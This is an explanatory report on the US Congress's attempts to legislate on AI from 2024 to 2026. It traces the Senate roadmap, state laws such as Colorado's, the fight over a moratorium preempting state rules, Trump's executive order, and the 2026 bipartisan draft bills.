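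Young explained the shortfall to Schneider by saying that support for the science funding had split "mostly" along party lines, with Democrats in favour and Republicans more sceptical. He was one of a handful of Republicans who spoke up for it. His argument for colleagues worried about the national debt was that debt matters as a share of the economy, and research makes the economy grow, so cutting research to reduce the debt can be self-defeating. The argument is sound if research pays off as well as Young believes, though it can justify almost any research budget. Young also conceded that members needed "more clarity" on exactly what the tens of billions would buy.

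In that interview, Young hoped that a second Trump administration would want to take credit for reviving American research. Instead, in 2025 it made steep cuts to research funding at agencies and universities, and proposed reducing the NSF's budget by more than half. Panchanathan resigned that April. On June 5, Politico released a live interview that Overly had recorded with Young at the AI+ Expo in Washington, under the title "The Republican case against Trump's research cuts". The 27-minute episode dealt with the tension between Young's support for research and his party's leader, according to Pod Engine's description. Congress rejected most of the proposed NSF cut, and in January 2026 it gave the agency about $8.75 billion for the year, roughly half of what the 2022 act had authorised.

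### What the Senate had passed by January 2025

Babin's firm, Akin, had told clients in *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) to look for results in the 2025 appropriations, the annual defence bill and the AI bills before the Senate Commerce Committee. Members had introduced more than 80 AI bills in 17 months, compared with 21 in the whole of the previous Congress.

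Only the defence bill, which included AI provisions for the military, became law before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Congress had not finished the regular 2025 appropriations and was funding the government with a stopgap bill, so the planned increase to $16 billion did not happen. The Commerce Committee approved several of Young's bills in July 2024, and Young urged the full Senate to pass them, GIANT FM reported. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, part of which the roadmap had specifically supported. Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell later had to reintroduce it, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young.

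The Senate did more on deepfakes and children's safety. In July 2024 it passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of fake sexual images sue, and a week later it passed the Kids Online Safety Act. In December it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act for the first time. All three dealt with subjects in the roadmap, but the House passed none of them before the Congress ended. Their sponsors had been working on these problems independently of Schumer's group, so the roadmap deserves only limited credit for the Senate votes.

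The senators who wrote the roadmap supported the CREATE AI Act, as did Venkatasubramanian, one of their sharpest critics. Young, Heinrich and Rounds reintroduced it on April 29, 2026, this time with the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026).

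## Why did the argument shift from writing a federal law to blocking state laws?

On May 16, 2024, the day after the Senate roadmap came out, POLITICO Tech covered AI bills in Colorado and Connecticut, which had gone ahead without Congress. Overly's guest was Mallory Culhane, who wrote Politico's Morning Tech newsletter. The tech industry had fought both bills. Connecticut's governor had threatened a veto and Colorado's was under pressure to do the same, according to the episode description on Apple Podcasts. The Connecticut bill died, but Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's bill on May 17.

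State laws changed what companies wanted from Congress. In 2023, a company that disliked the federal proposals could hope for gridlock. Once states began to regulate AI, gridlock no longer protected the company, and it had a reason to ask Congress to override the state laws. The Republicans who took control of both chambers in January 2025 were receptive, and reconciliation seemed to offer a way to pass an override without Democratic votes.

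### Colorado's law and the privacy precedent

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, wrote the state's AI law. It covers "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, for example. Companies that build or use these systems must guard against discrimination and tell people when one helps make an important decision about them. These duties were due to start in February 2026. On May 23, Rodriguez told Overly how the bill had passed and why there was "still a fight ahead", according to the description of Politico's *How did Colorado pass an AI law?* (2024).

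Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, asked Congress for national rules in *State AI laws spark specter of burdensome patchwork* before Polis signed Colorado's AI law. Polis himself asked for changes to the law and for federal action. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026, after businesses and local governments complained about the cost, MeriTalk reported. By May 2026, when Rodriguez introduced a rewrite, many officials had come to think the law was too strict to put into effect, according to TSS Colorado's *May 4 "Colorado Chamber Office Hours"*. Supporters of preemption can cite this as proof that states regulate badly, while opponents can answer that Colorado set about fixing the problem without help from Congress.

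Preemption had already divided Congress over data privacy. In April 2024 Overly and the privacy reporter Alfred Ng discussed a new federal privacy bill that had the support of two powerful committee chairs. Politico's description mentions "sticking points" without listing them, but preemption was one. The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws, and California officials objected that it would weaken protections their residents already had. A House committee cancelled its vote on the bill that June. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) included a warning that the disputes over preemption and liability that had blocked privacy legislation would also make an AI law hard to pass.

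### The House task force's step-by-step plan

Jay Obernolte thought Congress could still get ahead of the states. He told Overly at Politico's summit in September 2024 that the House could pass more than a dozen AI bills that year. Politico published the interview as *Obernolte: Sorry, California. DC will set the AI agenda*, though an editor may have written that title. California's legislature had just passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

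On October 22, Overly interviewed another member of the House AI task force, Ami Bera, a California Democrat and physician particularly interested in AI in health care. The description of Politico's *How one doctor-turned-lawmaker wants to regulate AI* (2024) called the task force's forthcoming report a "bipartisan wish list". Overly and Bera also discussed whether the election would affect what Congress did.

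The task force published its report on December 17. The report has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The members wanted to regulate AI sector by sector, so that the agency overseeing medicine, for example, would also oversee AI in medicine. They also wanted Congress to make policy in small steps (Route Fifty, 2024, *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report*). They listed several options for preempting state laws, including national minimum or maximum standards, but didn't choose one.

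Obernolte argued in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker favors 'issue by issue' approach to AI regulation* (2025) that Congress should pass a bill on a few AI issues, see what it had missed and pass another. AI was changing so fast, he said, that rules appropriate today might not suit tomorrow. He wanted to handle preemption the same way. Congress would decide, for instance, whether states or the federal government should oversee the use of AI to set insurance rates, then move on to the next issue.

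This advice makes sense for a legislature that passes bills regularly, because a later bill can fix gaps in the first. But Congress had not managed to pass a first one, and Obernolte conceded that there wasn't "a lot of optimism" that it could. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the vetoed California bill, had said he felt "obligated" to propose rules because Congress had done so little.

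Congress's record supports Wiener's point. In 2023 and 2024, it considered 158 bills that mentioned AI but passed no comprehensive law, according to a Brennan Center count in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). It did pass some AI provisions in the annual defence bill. The next Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which its Republican co-author, Ted Cruz, called "the only law in modern times regulating AI" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. Cruz was praising his own bill, but it is hard to name another federal law from those years that put AI-specific duties on private companies.

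The description of Obernolte's interview doesn't name his dozen bills, so readers can't use it to check how many the House passed. The prediction in the title had held up poorly by June 2026. California, New York and Illinois all had safety laws for the most advanced models by then, and Congress had not passed one.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case for preemption

The mood in Washington had also changed. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to regulate AI. At another in May 2025, where the main concern was beating China, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to the R Street Institute. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

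Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, had made that argument on POLITICO Tech on February 4, 2025, days after a release by the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to preempt state rules on how companies develop AI, according to the description of Politico's *How should states regulate AI?* (2025). Perault published his reasoning the same day in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025).

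He would give Congress responsibility for the design, construction and performance of AI models. States would keep enforcing their consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and antitrust laws when somebody misused AI. He wrote that Texas and California shouldn't set policy for AI models, just as they didn't set it for the space race. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to each state's rules, but a startup may not have one full-time lawyer. If American developers fell behind, customers would buy from China.

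Perault said much less about what Congress should require of developers. He closed by arguing that governments should regulate the use of AI "rather than its development", and Marketplace reported two days later that he wanted regulators to stay far away from model development. Together, his proposals would give Congress sole authority over how companies build models, but he would have Congress leave it unused. That position is consistent for someone who thinks only misuse is dangerous, but people who think a model itself can be dangerous would lose state protections and might get no federal ones in their place.

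Perault also raised an option from the House report, a moratorium on state regulation for a set period while researchers gathered evidence. House Republicans proposed a moratorium three months later.

### How the moratorium entered a budget bill and left it

On May 11, 2025, Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published text that would bar states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quoted the text. The moratorium went well beyond the division Perault had proposed, because it covered how people use AI as well as how companies build it.

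Republicans put the moratorium in a reconciliation package of tax and spending measures. The House approved the package 215 to 214 on May 22, after adding an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

That day Overly discussed the moratorium with Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. According to the description of Politico's *The 'big, beautiful bill' to ban state AI laws* (2025), industry backed the moratorium, state attorneys general and "AI safety hawks" opposed it, and even some opponents of tech regulation found it too broad and too long. Hammond may have shared that last view, but the description doesn't attribute it to him. Daniel Cochrane, a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, did share it. He wanted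 Congress to block only burdensome bills like those in California and Colorado, and otherwise leave states free to act until there was a federal framework.

The moratorium then had to comply with the Senate's rule against reconciliation provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, revised it so that states would have to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

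Tying the moratorium to broadband funding satisfied the budget reconciliation rule, but it gave more senators a reason to object, since even those with no opinion on AI could worry about rural internet access. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the new money at $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said later wording threatened the whole $42 billion programme. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected because of the grants and others because they valued their own states' AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the measure.

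Marsha Blackburn's home state of Tennessee had one of those laws, the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI imitation. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. Blackburn said the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (2025).

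Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium opposed preemption. Cruz backed the amendment after the compromise collapsed, remarking that many colleagues would rather not vote on the question. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, also blamed its defeat on how Republicans had drafted it to fit reconciliation. But Cruz probably would not have given up a provision he had championed for weeks if he had been sure of the simple majority he needed.

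### The arguments for and against overriding the states

Preemption is easiest to defend for rules about how companies build models. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it across the country, so one large state's rules on training can bind a company everywhere, including in places whose voters had no say. According to a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, California, New York, Texas or Florida "could set the rules for the nation". Cruz and Obernolte both pointed out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The case for preemption is much weaker for a law on how a state's landlords may use AI to choose tenants, for example, because landlords elsewhere can ignore it.

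The main argument against the moratorium was that it offered no federal rules in exchange. According to the Center for American Progress, states had acted only because Congress hadn't, and few of their laws had yet taken effect. Supporters often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, mostly in state legislatures, a figure that appears in the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. But most bills never become law. Reason reported that the Senate vote left nearly 100 state AI laws in force, so much of the "patchwork" that supporters feared did not yet exist.

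Ted Lieu, who led the House task force with Obernolte, accepted that state-by-state regulation was inefficient. But he said in December 2025 that state rules "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*. He and many supporters of preemption agreed that one national standard would be better than 50 different ones, but disagreed about whether Congress could override the states before it had a standard. If Congress overrode the states first, companies would have the relief they wanted and would lose their main reason to support a federal law. To do both together, Congress would have to settle the questions about testing, liability and enforcement that the Senate's working group had left open.

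### From Cruz's second attempt to Trump's order

Despite the Senate vote, Cruz called the moratorium "not at all dead" on September 16, 2025, according to Whitford (2025), in *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*. He told Politico's summit the same day that the country needed "one clear federal standard". Two days later, Overly discussed the summit, including Cruz's comments, with Brendan Bordelon and Anthony Adragna. The bill Cruz was promoting at the time, his SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies ask regulators to waive or modify existing rules, but it would not supply the federal standard he had called for.

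Republicans next tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but failed again in December. Trump then announced that he would act by executive order. In the December 11 episode, Overly discussed the plan with Bordelon and Gabby Miller. According to the episode description on the podcast directory Play Podcasts, an order "aimed at banning state AI laws" would please Silicon Valley, anger some Republicans and start a legal battle with the states.

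Trump signed the order that day, but a president can't repeal a state law. The order directed officials to identify state laws they considered onerous and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Six months later, the laws in California, New York and Illinois were still on the books, which left it to Congress to override them.

The correction to that episode concerned Andreessen Horowitz's policy position, but Politico didn't explain what it had got wrong. The firm's position is easy to misstate because a phrase like "banning state AI laws" leaves out Perault's distinction between building models and using them.

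### Federal legislation in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a comprehensive AI law nor a preemption law, but supporters of preemption had begun to offer federal rules along with it. Obernolte had voted for the House package containing the moratorium. In February 2026, however, he said he hoped to avoid a moratorium and pass a federal framework and preemption "at the same time in the same piece of legislation", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026).

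On June 4 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had been Overly's guest the previous August, joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how the models are used. Perault had made almost exactly the same distinction on the show 16 months earlier.

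Unlike Perault, Obernolte and Trahan proposed substantial duties for developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build the most advanced models would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. Obernolte had moved far from his issue-by-issue approach, although the three-year limit would still force Congress to revisit the subject.

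Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn existing state protections into a "federal ceiling", so states couldn't respond to new dangers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that the draft addressed catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

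By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger proposal. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models goes far beyond anything in the 2024 roadmap.

In the November midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) judge in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. From January, Trahan's party will decide which bills reach the House floor. Most bills will still need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, who has tried to override the states without Congress, can veto whatever passes.
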